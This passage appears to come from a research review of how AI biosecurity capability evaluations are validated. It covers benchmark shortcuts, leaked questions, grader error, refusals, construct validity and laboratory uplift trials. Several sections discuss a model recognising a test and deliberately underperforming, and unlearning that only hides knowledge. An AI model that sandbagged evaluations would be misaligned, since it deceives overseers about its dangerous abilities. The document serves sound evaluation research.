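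Dependence can also lower the result. Evaluators usually test a step with sound starting materials or correct information, whereas a real attempt would carry over any earlier mistakes. The 0.9 might then apply only when every earlier step had gone well. Without an assumption about how the steps are related, we can conclude from the eight separate probabilities only that the overall probability is between 0 and 0.5. The upper limit is 0.5 because nobody can complete the whole process more often than its hardest step.

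Retries change the result even more. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Three attempts raise a 0.5 chance to 0.875 and a 0.9 chance to 0.999. Someone who could try every step three times would have about a 0.67 chance of completing the process, compared with 0.07 for a single attempt at each step. If they discovered failures only at the end and had to start over, the chance that at least one of three full attempts would succeed is only 0.21.

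The difference comes from being able to detect a failure and repeat only the step that went wrong. A model that helps people notice and diagnose mistakes could therefore add more risk than its single-attempt scores suggest, which is a good reason to test troubleshooting. But retries take time and materials, and a person who fails because they lack a skill may fail again for the same reason. Ackerman and colleagues found that a biological threat often develops through feedback loops and alternative routes, so they preferred the word "schema" to "chain". An evaluator who multiplies the values for each step should therefore publish the assumed order, the number of attempts and the values for untested steps, and show how much each one affects the total.

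## Checking that the score reflects biological ability

Calculations like these start from measured scores, and many factors besides biological ability can change a score. Factors that lower it are the main threat to a rule-out.

| What changes the score | Usual direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taking shortcuts | Up | Show the model the answer options without the question |
| Leaked questions | Up | Compare results on new or reworded questions |
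| Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions | Down, mostly for able models | Ask specialists to review suspicious items |
| Grader error | Towards the middle | Have experts re-mark a random sample |
| Weak elicitation | Down | Try more prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning |
| Refusals | Down for the raw score, either way for the corrected one | Test a version without safeguards |
| Training or selecting models against the test | Either way | Use items that the developer has not seen |
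| A model recognising the test | Usually down | Vary the setting and fine-tune on similar tasks |

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, offers four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, so someone who knew no biology could score 42% by always choosing it. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct, and Gemma 2B, a small Google model, tended to choose them whatever the other options were. Gemma answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. It still answered 39 of those correctly in every order when the researchers removed the question text.

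*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, in which three language models saw only the answer options and scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, that number would have been only about 180, so the models were probably responding to the same clues.

The team then scored several models on the remaining 868 questions. They also tried a version that hid the options from the model. They calculated how likely the model was to produce each option and counted the most likely one as its answer. This version omits 197 questions that do not work without the options.

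| Model | All questions | Without the 405 | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Unfiltered model trained for the study | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

These drops in score probably overstate the effect of shortcuts. Removing questions that models tend to get right will lower scores even if some of those questions are sound, and hiding the options changes the task as well as removing clues. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, also points out that a model may work out the missing question from the options, which can take real knowledge. The toolkit therefore asks models to guess the question, and reports a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. Some of the 405 questions might pass that stricter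 check.

The order of the options matters less for WMDP-Bio. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without generating text. JEV's answer changed on 10.6% of the biology questions when the options were shown in four different orders, compared with 2.4% when the same order was run four times. Overall accuracy varied by only 1.3 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. An evaluator can therefore trust the overall accuracy more than any claim about which questions the model can answer. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, 37.4% of the answers changed, so a benchmark that passes this check in one subject may fail it in another.

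### Leaked questions

Anyone can download WMDP, so its questions may end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Learning the same fact from a research paper is different, because that knowledge would also help with questions outside the test.

One way to check whether leaked questions explain a score is to test a model whose training data ends before the benchmark's release. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 in their audit because its reported training data ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released. It scored 54.7% from the answer options alone, the highest of the three models, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain that result.

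Evaluators can also reword the questions. JEV scored 85.2% on WMDP-Bio and 80.1% on a paraphrased version. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but the paraphrased version has only 811 questions, and those may be harder. It would be better to compare the original and reworded forms of the same questions.

Private questions are less likely to leak, but testing a model through its developer's online service sends the questions to the developer. Outside evaluators therefore need the developer to agree not to keep the questions or train on them.

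### Answer keys and graders

A wrong answer key lowers the scores of models that answer correctly. It has little effect on a weak model's score, since that model would often have been wrong anyway. Faulty items also limit how high any model can score.

Faulty questions and answers are common enough to matter in biology benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that experts who re-reviewed 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, revised the question, the answer or both in 17. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which also covers BixBench, found questions that did not specify which total to divide by, which samples to leave out or which version of a database to use. A model could answer such a question with a reasonable analysis and still get no marks.

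Specialists rarely have time to recheck every question, so evaluators need a way to find the suspicious ones. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 questions and reviewed the questions with extreme results, such as those that almost every model got wrong. It removed two questions and withheld 19 for revision. The reviewers belonged to the consortium that produced the benchmark, and some may have known who wrote each question. The method would also miss an error in the answer key if half the models happened to give the same wrong answer as the key.

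*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the pattern of results across test items to find faulty ones. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on each item too, so an item that breaks this pattern may be faulty. The method flagged 50 items per benchmark, and manual inspection confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. It is a good way to choose which items specialists should review, but it cannot estimate how many of the unflagged items are faulty.

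Errors can spread when one benchmark reuses questions from another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced wrong answers in the JudgeBench benchmark to MMLU-Pro, one of its sources. Scoring programs can also be faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes seven scoring faults, one of which the researchers introduced while fixing another, and notes that faulty programs can produce plausible numbers. A simple precaution is to run the program on answers whose marks are already known, including refusals and correct answers in an unusual format.

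Open-ended answers need a grader, and many evaluators now use an automated one. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models write instructions for common laboratory techniques, then used an automated grader to mark them against a rubric. In preliminary checks, the grader scored answers about as well as human experts did, but the researchers called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. They also had difficulty writing rubrics that properly accounted for the order of steps. If a rubric only checks whether each step is present, instructions that would fail because their steps are out of order could still get full marks.

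A grader can match the experts' average and still make many mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of good answers, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a good answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a bad one. The measured score is then

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of good answers (*s* = 0.9) and 10% of bad ones (*f* = 0.1). A model with 50% good answers scores exactly 50%, so its score doesn't reveal that the grader misjudges one answer in ten. A model with 20% good answers scores 26%, and one with 80% scores 74%, so the grader understates the gap between weak and strong models.

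Evaluators can estimate *s* and *f* by having experts re-mark a random sample of answers, then use the estimates to correct the score. They should repeat this for new models, because a more fluent model may write bad answers that are harder to spot. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest in the RAND study, so its check provides little evidence of how accurately graders mark answers from models released since.

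### Weak elicitation

A model may have the knowledge a task requires and still fail because of how evaluators run the test. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found strong biological reasoning on computer-based tasks. The later version sometimes lost marks for simple mistakes, such as incorrect indentation in a Python script, which a user who can program would fix in seconds. If the score is meant to support a claim about such a user, the low mark is misleading, so the evaluator should let the model see the error message and try again.

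The choice of tools can matter even more. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology from the training data of small language models. The models lacked much of that information but could use it when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A poor score on a closed-book test would therefore not justify a rule-out when users can give the model search results.

A model may also score poorly because it is unfamiliar with the test format. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing material that might teach the relevant biology. Accuracy on the 868-question version of WMDP-Bio rose from 43.6% to 45.6% for the unfiltered model and from 33.9% to 35.8% for the filtered one. The gap between them barely changed, which suggests that the filtered model did know less biology.

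Few published scores come with a check like this. A useful report would show how the score changes as evaluators add prompts, tools, computing time and training. If the score is still rising when they run out of money, the last result is a lower bound on the model's ability. For models whose weights anyone can download, evaluators should include fine-tuning, since users can do it too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers used fine-tuning to restore a modest amount of the virus-related ability that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out.

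### Refusals

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how much refusals can affect a comparison. OpenAI's usual filter on biological content was off during testing, but the model could still decline to answer. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with pathogens of particular concern, the later version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. Two older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, scored higher on the questions they answered, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

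Evaluators can count each refusal as a wrong answer, which gives the raw score, or leave refused items out, which gives the refusal-corrected score. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 items and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. Its raw score is 8% and its corrected score is 80%. With only ten answers, the 95% interval around the corrected score runs from about 49% to 94%.

Even that wide interval is valid only if the items the model answered are representative of the full test. They probably are not, because models are more likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. Without that assumption, the model's ability on the full test could be anywhere from 8%, if it could answer none of the 90 refused items, to 98%, if it could answer all of them.

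More generally, if a model refuses a share *r* of the items and its accuracy on the others is *c*, its accuracy on the full test must lie between

(1 − *r*)*c* and (1 − *r*)*c* + *r*.

The width of this range is always *r*. For Opus 4's result on the pathogen test, the range is therefore more than 90 points wide, so the result cannot show whether Opus 4 has more knowledge of these pathogens than GPT-5.5.

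Smaller refusal rates can still change a ranking. On World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% and refused about 16% of the questions. If refusals counted as wrong answers, its raw score was about 48%, and its ability on the full set could be anywhere from 48% to 64%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%. GPT-5.4 ranks higher on the corrected score and lower on the raw one, so the result does not establish which model has more of this knowledge.

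The calculation also assumes that a refusal contains nothing useful. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent uses biological AI models to design proteins, and found that it often refused but then gave a safer alternative that included much of the answer to the original task. On several tasks its raw accuracy was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which would be impossible if refusals earned no marks. On one planning task every run contained a refusal, so there was no corrected score to report, although many of the answers met many of the marking criteria.

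The same thing happened on one of the three tasks in ABC-Bench, where GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the runs but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio's corrected score for ABLE leaves out any run with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to complete the task. Evaluators should instead record whether the model refused and, separately, how much of the task its answer completed.

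A model with a low refusal rate may still answer less fully than it could. Three specialists questioned the two versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours and found that the models often replied to risky questions with brief, general advice. On a test, such a reply could lose marks without counting as a refusal.

The best solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic did in its planning trial. Outside evaluators often cannot get such a version, but they can still publish the refusal rate, both scores and the full range, and compare models on the questions that every model answered.

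Refusal rates are useful for judging safeguards. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for this purpose, with 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Comparing models' safeguards also requires testing them under the same conditions. SecureBio could not conclude that GPT-5.5 had weaker safeguards than GPT-5.4, because it had tested GPT-5.4 with safety filters that were off for GPT-5.5.

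### Simple statistics in DNA and protein tests

Biological AI models that work only with sequences cannot refuse a request in words, but their tests can contain shortcuts too. Many benchmarks ask a model to sort DNA sequences into groups, such as those that help switch on a gene and those that do not. If one group contains more of certain letters, a model can score well by counting them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that letter composition, sequence length or codon usage (how often a sequence uses each three-letter code) may be enough to solve some benchmarks, but it offers no measurements of its own.

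In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) measured the effect of composition across 57 datasets. They counted how often each of the 4,096 possible runs of six DNA letters appeared in a sequence, and trained a simple classifier on the counts. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the internal features of five DNA models, without fine-tuning the models. Finally, they combined the counts with the features to see whether the features added anything. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

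| Model | Datasets on which letter counts alone beat the model's features | Average change from adding the features to the counts |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 13 of 57 | +0.072 |
| Caduceus | 26 of 57 | +0.022 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | −0.016 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | −0.034 |
| Evo 2 (1B version) | 52 of 57 | −0.075 |

For most of these models, a good score on such a dataset would be weak evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to composition. NTv3 is an exception because it relied much more on the order of the sequence than DNABERT-2 did. When Civale and colleagues rearranged each sequence without changing its six-letter counts and retrained the classifier, NTv3's average score fell by 0.079, compared with 0.013 for DNABERT-2.

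The poor result for Evo 2 may partly reflect weak elicitation. Its average score rose from 0.245 to 0.295 when Civale and colleagues summarised its features differently, and they did not test fine-tuned models. The datasets come from general genomics, so the study cannot show how many misuse evaluations have the same fault.

Some benchmarks depend much less on composition. *LAMBDA*, which tests whether models can find viral DNA in bacteria, shuffled each sequence while keeping its proportions of the letters G and C. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.13 on the same correlation scale, so these proportions explained only a small part of the models' success.

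The choice of negative examples, the sequences that lack the feature of interest, often determines how easily a model can score well by using a shortcut. In *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise where yeast starts copying its DNA. DNABERT's accuracy was 0.83 when the negatives came from random parts of the genome. It fell to 0.72 when the negatives contained a short pattern typical of the real sites, so the model had to find some other difference. All the sequences were 500 letters long, so the model could not use length as a clue.

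Evaluators of biological AI models should publish the scores of simple baselines that use only a sequence's composition or only its length. They should also keep closely related sequences on the same side of the split between training and test data, because a near-copy of a test sequence in the training data works much like a leaked question. For this reason, *SafeBench-Seq* (2025), a benchmark for recognising hazardous proteins, groups related proteins before splitting the data.

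### When decisions depend on the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to change its value. On a hazardous-capability test, the incentive is to lower the score. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among nine widespread problems with AI benchmarks.

Scores can be misleadingly low even when nobody intends to deceive. Researchers who use WMDP to develop unlearning methods keep the ones that lower the score most, and some of those methods may mainly change how a model answers WMDP's questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that hazardous information can remain detectable inside a model after tests of its answers suggest it is gone. A low score is more convincing if the model also scores low on questions that nobody used while developing the method, and if the score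 stays low after fine-tuning.

Choosing which result to report can have a similar effect. Suppose a model's score varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of ten scores will on average be about 4.6 points below the model's true score, which could be enough to keep the reported score under a threshold. A developer can prevent this by deciding in advance how many runs to do and how to combine their scores.

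A model can also distort the result if it recognises that it is being tested. It might answer more cautiously than it would for an ordinary user, or deliberately give wrong answers, which could look as if it did not know the right ones. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 consistently recognised high-risk prompts, but the model was responding to the dangerous topic rather than to being tested, and its caution was visible in the transcripts.

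This weakens a rule-out much more than a finding of danger, since a model cannot easily fake an ability that it lacks. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model that tries its best does badly on the test 3% of the time, and a harmless one does badly 95% of the time. After a poor score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.2 × 0.03) / (0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.8%.

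If 5% of dangerous models would recognise the test and deliberately fail, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous rises to 2.0%. If 20% would, it rises to 5.6%. When a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier illustration, only the chance before either increase would be low enough to justify leaving the safeguards off.

Developers still rely on rule-outs for their most serious thresholds. According to Marshall and colleagues' summary of recent safety reports, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 but judged the model to be below the company's threshold for helping experts develop new kinds of biological weapon. Google DeepMind similarly placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction. Both conclusions assume that the model showed its full ability during testing.

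Evaluators can test that assumption by presenting the same biological problem as an exam question and as an ordinary request. A large difference between the scores would suggest that the setting affects the model's effort, but similar scores could mean that the model identified both as tests. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers to similar problems is a stronger check. If a small amount of training raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. A small improvement makes deliberate failure less likely but doesn't exclude it, so a developer who uses a low score to rule out an ability should publish the fine-tuning result alongside the original score.

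## Comparing the evaluation with other tests

A test can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong ability. A virology test with a sound answer key, no leaked questions and a cooperative model might mostly reflect how well the model reads long questions. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the test with others. Scores on tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity).

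The comparison needs at least one other test of the same construct, preferably in a different format, and several tests of other constructs. The evaluator runs them all on the same models, ranks the models on each test and calculates the correlation between every pair of rankings. The evaluator also needs to treat refusals the same way on every test, because a model that refuses one biology test and answers another will make the two tests appear to measure different things.

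### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed organising these correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The investigator measures each trait with each method and puts all the correlations in one table. For biological evaluations, the traits would be constructs such as troubleshooting, and the methods would be formats such as multiple-choice questions or agent tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements of information gathering, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, which could serve as the traits.

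The smallest useful matrix has two traits and two methods. The correlations below are only an illustration.

| | Troubleshooting, multiple choice | Planning, multiple choice | Troubleshooting, agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, multiple choice | 0.85 | | |
| Troubleshooting, agent task | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Planning, agent task | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The two troubleshooting tests correlate at 0.60 and the two planning tests at 0.62, while pairs that differ in both ability and format correlate at about 0.5. This is some evidence that troubleshooting and planning are separate abilities. But pairs that share only a format correlate at 0.80 and 0.85, so a model's ranking depends more on the format than on the ability being tested. An evaluator with only the two multiple-choice tests could not tell whether their correlation came from a shared ability or just a shared format.

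### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Few benchmark makers build tests in matching sets like this, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the matrix to existing benchmarks. The team ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and gave each benchmark one of 11 labels based on what its makers said it measured. The capability labels included reasoning and knowledge, and the safety labels included refusal and bias. The team dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores mainly reflected whether models followed the answer format.

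Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders. But benchmarks with different labels often agreed just as closely, so a high correlation between two reasoning tests did not show that they measured reasoning in particular. Summarisation was the exception. Many safety benchmarks failed the convergent check, with correlations near or below zero between some pairs that shared a label.

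Desai and colleagues also compared the benchmarks item by item, using item response theory, which estimates models' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions to 80% of the answers. One version gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They tested both versions on the remaining answers, measuring the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different things, the version with separate abilities should predict noticeably better.

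| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both safety, with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, a reasoning test and a knowledge test had slightly more in common than two reasoning tests did. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so one shared ability could not describe both.

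Benchmarks also agreed more when they shared a design. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark were more similar than rankings for gender bias from different benchmarks. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did. But language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the effect of the format is hard to separate from the effect of measuring refusal.

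The same correlations can show that a test measures something other than what its name suggests. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions that can't be answered from the text, and the correct response is to say so. A model may instead answer with a stereotype because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An evaluator could check a virology test the same way, by comparing its average correlation with other biology tests to its average correlation with general reasoning tests.

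The only biosecurity test among these benchmarks was part of WMDP, and the WMDP result is hard to use because Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its rank is a poor measure of its knowledge. The finding about capability labels probably carries over to biology, since most biology question sets need a mixture of knowledge and reasoning. The weak agreement between safety benchmarks is less relevant because many of them test how a model behaves, whereas misuse evaluations mostly test what it can do. Because the team released its scores, someone with a new biology test could check fairly easily how it relates to these benchmarks by running it on some of the same models and calculating the correlations.

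Correlations between tests depend on which models are included. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The largest of these will outscore the smallest on almost any test, so correlations across the whole range will be higher than correlations among a few leading models of similar ability. A developer who needs to distinguish between leading models should calculate the correlations for that group separately.

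### General ability and model size

A "general factor" is a single ability that explains much of the variation in scores on every test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies that suggest language models have one. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models, and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Desai and colleagues did not correct for a general factor, which may be why their capability labels were so hard to tell apart.

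To look for such factors, researchers treat a model's score on test *i* as a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities, plus error:

*x*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ + *L*ᵢ₂*f*₂ + … + *L*ᵢₖ*f*ₖ + *e*ᵢ.

The abilities are *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, each weight *L* is how much the test depends on an ability, and *e*ᵢ is everything specific to the test. A general factor has a large weight on every test. In a set of tests with good convergent and discriminant validity, two biology tests would have large weights on the same ability, and a mathematics test would have a small weight on it.

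Kearns suspected that the general factor largely reflected model size. The thesis therefore proposes a statistical model that separates scale from specific abilities. Each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and scores follow an S-shaped curve that levels off near the guessing rate and near 100%. Kearns fitted the statistical model to scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a general benchmark.

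In an ordinary factor model, the largest factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's model, the two largest explained 41% and 36%, which looks more like two distinct abilities. Most of this change seems to come from the curve, because a version with the curve but not model size gave 41% and 37%. Kearns's model also predicted results on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

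Model size explains only some of the agreement between tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Better training data or methods could also improve many abilities at once. Biosecurity evaluators often cannot correct for size, because developers of leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but they can correct for scores on general tests instead.

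### A worked example

Suppose two biology tests correlate at 0.90 with each other, and each correlates at 0.92 with a mathematics test. The biology tests agree closely, but each agrees even more closely with mathematics. The partial correlation estimates how far the biology tests would still agree among models with the same mathematics score. For biology tests *A* and *B* and mathematics test *M*, it is

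(*r*_AB − *r*_AM × *r*_BM) / √((1 − *r*_AM²)(1 − *r*_BM²)).

With these numbers, that gives

(0.90 − 0.92²) / (1 − 0.92²) = 0.0536 / 0.1536 = 0.35.

Small changes in the correlations have a large effect on this result. If each biology test correlated at 0.90 with mathematics, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and at 0.95 it would be about zero. Sampling error is also large. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval around 0.35 runs from about −0.13 to 0.69. Models from the same family are not independent, so the real uncertainty would usually be greater.

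Even a precise value of 0.35 would not prove that the biology tests share any specifically biological ability. No mathematics test measures general ability perfectly, so some general ability remains in the biology scores after the correction. Suppose the three tests share only general ability, which correlates at 0.95 with each biology test and at 0.97 with the mathematics test. The biology tests would then correlate at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 with each other and at 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92 with the mathematics test, as in the example.

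Evaluators can reduce this problem by correcting for the factor common to several general tests, such as those of mathematics, programming and law. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar correction for their own data. Evaluators should leave the biology tests out when calculating this factor, or the correction will remove some of the ability they want to measure.

### Invalid or merely redundant

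If a biology test tracks general ability almost perfectly, a mathematics test would rank models in much the same order. This is evidence against any claim by the test's makers that it measures a distinct skill in virology. Kearns similarly argues that if mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other no better than with history trivia, they give no reason to treat mathematical ability as a separate attribute. On this view, the biology test is invalid for its stated purpose, and a developer could not use it to show that a model was unusually good at biology for its general level.

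The other answer is that the test is valid but redundant. Two different abilities can rise together, so scores on tests of each can correlate across models. Children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age, so scores on the two would correlate strongly across a whole school, even though the reading test doesn't measure arithmetic. Models may likewise improve at biology and mathematics together because each generation has more training data and computing power.

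For decisions about safeguards, the second answer is usually better, as long as the items cover the biology well. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as troubleshoot an experiment. A mathematics score cannot show whether the model can do that, even if it predicts the model's rank.

The redundancy also disappears if a developer changes one ability without the other. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored about 10 points lower than their unfiltered one on the shortened version of WMDP-Bio, and a mathematics test would probably not have shown this difference. Deliberate changes like this are better evidence of discriminant validity than correlations across ordinary models, because the researchers know which ability they tried to change.

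Two tests can have a low correlation without either being faulty. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not be related. A suite of biological evaluations may be similar, since a model could be good at planning experiments and poor at troubleshooting them. Evaluators should expect two tests of troubleshooting to agree, but not necessarily a troubleshooting test and a planning test.

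### Refusal rate as a proxy for risk

A refusal rate combines a model's overall caution with its ability to tell risky requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with 47 sets of three prompts. Each set repeats the same kind of protein-design task with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target. The paper uses Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on risky ones, to measure how well 19 models distinguished between these levels of risk.

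If one model refuses a third of the prompts at every level and another refuses all the dual-use prompts and nothing else, both have an overall refusal rate of 33%, but J is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. In the actual results, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Nine of the 18 leading models also tended to hedge on dual-use prompts while still giving some help, which a count of refusals does not measure. A high J is not necessarily desirable, though, because the dual-use prompts were legitimate research questions.

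*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates on the two sets correlated at 0.91. Some correlation is unsurprising because a strict provider will refuse more of everything, and the 16 combinations included only ten models from four companies. A more telling result is that nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from providers' filters before the model began reasoning about the task, so they are little evidence of whether the model could recognise the hazard.

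In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain why refusals predicted functional risk poorly on SPIKE-Bench, their set of 631 requests to design toxin-like proteins. They tested 32 language models and used software to estimate whether each answer contained a plausible protein and whether that protein was likely to be toxic. A model's functional harmfulness rate is the share of requests for which it complied and produced a protein that the software rated as both plausible and likely to be toxic.

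Across all 32 models, the correlation between refusal rate and harmfulness rate was −0.05. The five models that refused more than 90% of the requests all had harmfulness rates of 1.1% or less, so near-total refusal kept harmful output low. But among the other 27, models that refused more tended to have higher harmfulness rates, with a correlation of 0.47. Quan and colleagues attribute this to ability, because the models that refused some requests were also better at producing usable sequences.

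Refusals can hide a difference in ability between models. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and had a harmfulness rate of 24.1%, while DeepSeek-V3 refused none and had a rate of 24.4%. Among the requests each model accepted, the rates are about 42% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.2 was apparently more capable, but its refusals lowered its overall rate to about DeepSeek-V3's.

The harmfulness rate is only a computational proxy, as Quan and colleagues acknowledge. Their toxicity software uses only a protein's amino-acid composition, so it may be open to the same kind of shortcut as the DNA benchmarks. It also did little to separate the models. For models with harmfulness rates of at least 1%, the software typically classed about 95% of the sequences as toxic, and most of the differences between models came from whether the sequences resembled real proteins. When Quan and colleagues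 had language models judge the answers instead, the best judge flagged only 17.5% of the sequences that had passed the software's checks. Laboratory results would be needed to show which of the two methods is more accurate.

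## Comparing the evaluation with laboratory results

Laboratory results are also the closest available criterion for claims about uplift. If a benchmark is a valid guide to uplift, models that score higher on it should help people more in harmless laboratory trials.

Benchmark makers can rarely compare their results with laboratory results themselves. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA), evaluates the plan but doesn't measure whether following it improves laboratory results. Its simulator also reports only the first error that would block the work, so it doesn't test the later steps of a failed plan.

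### How large a trial needs to be

SecureBio ranks laboratory trials above in silico evaluations in its hierarchy of evidence, but only if researchers run them well. It considers a study of ten friends in a laboratory rented for a weekend to be hardly better than anecdote, so a weak trial can be worse evidence than a good benchmark. Even a large trial can mislead if the tasks are too hard or the time is too short. It may also fail to persuade someone who worries about a different kind of attacker, such as a person with some training.

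A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published in 2025, shows the problem with small samples. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a routine multi-day task with bacteria, some with an AI reasoning model and the others with only the internet. The results favoured the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, only a very large difference could have been significant. Suppose four out of five people succeeded with AI and one out of five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 10% of the time.

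### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

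The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

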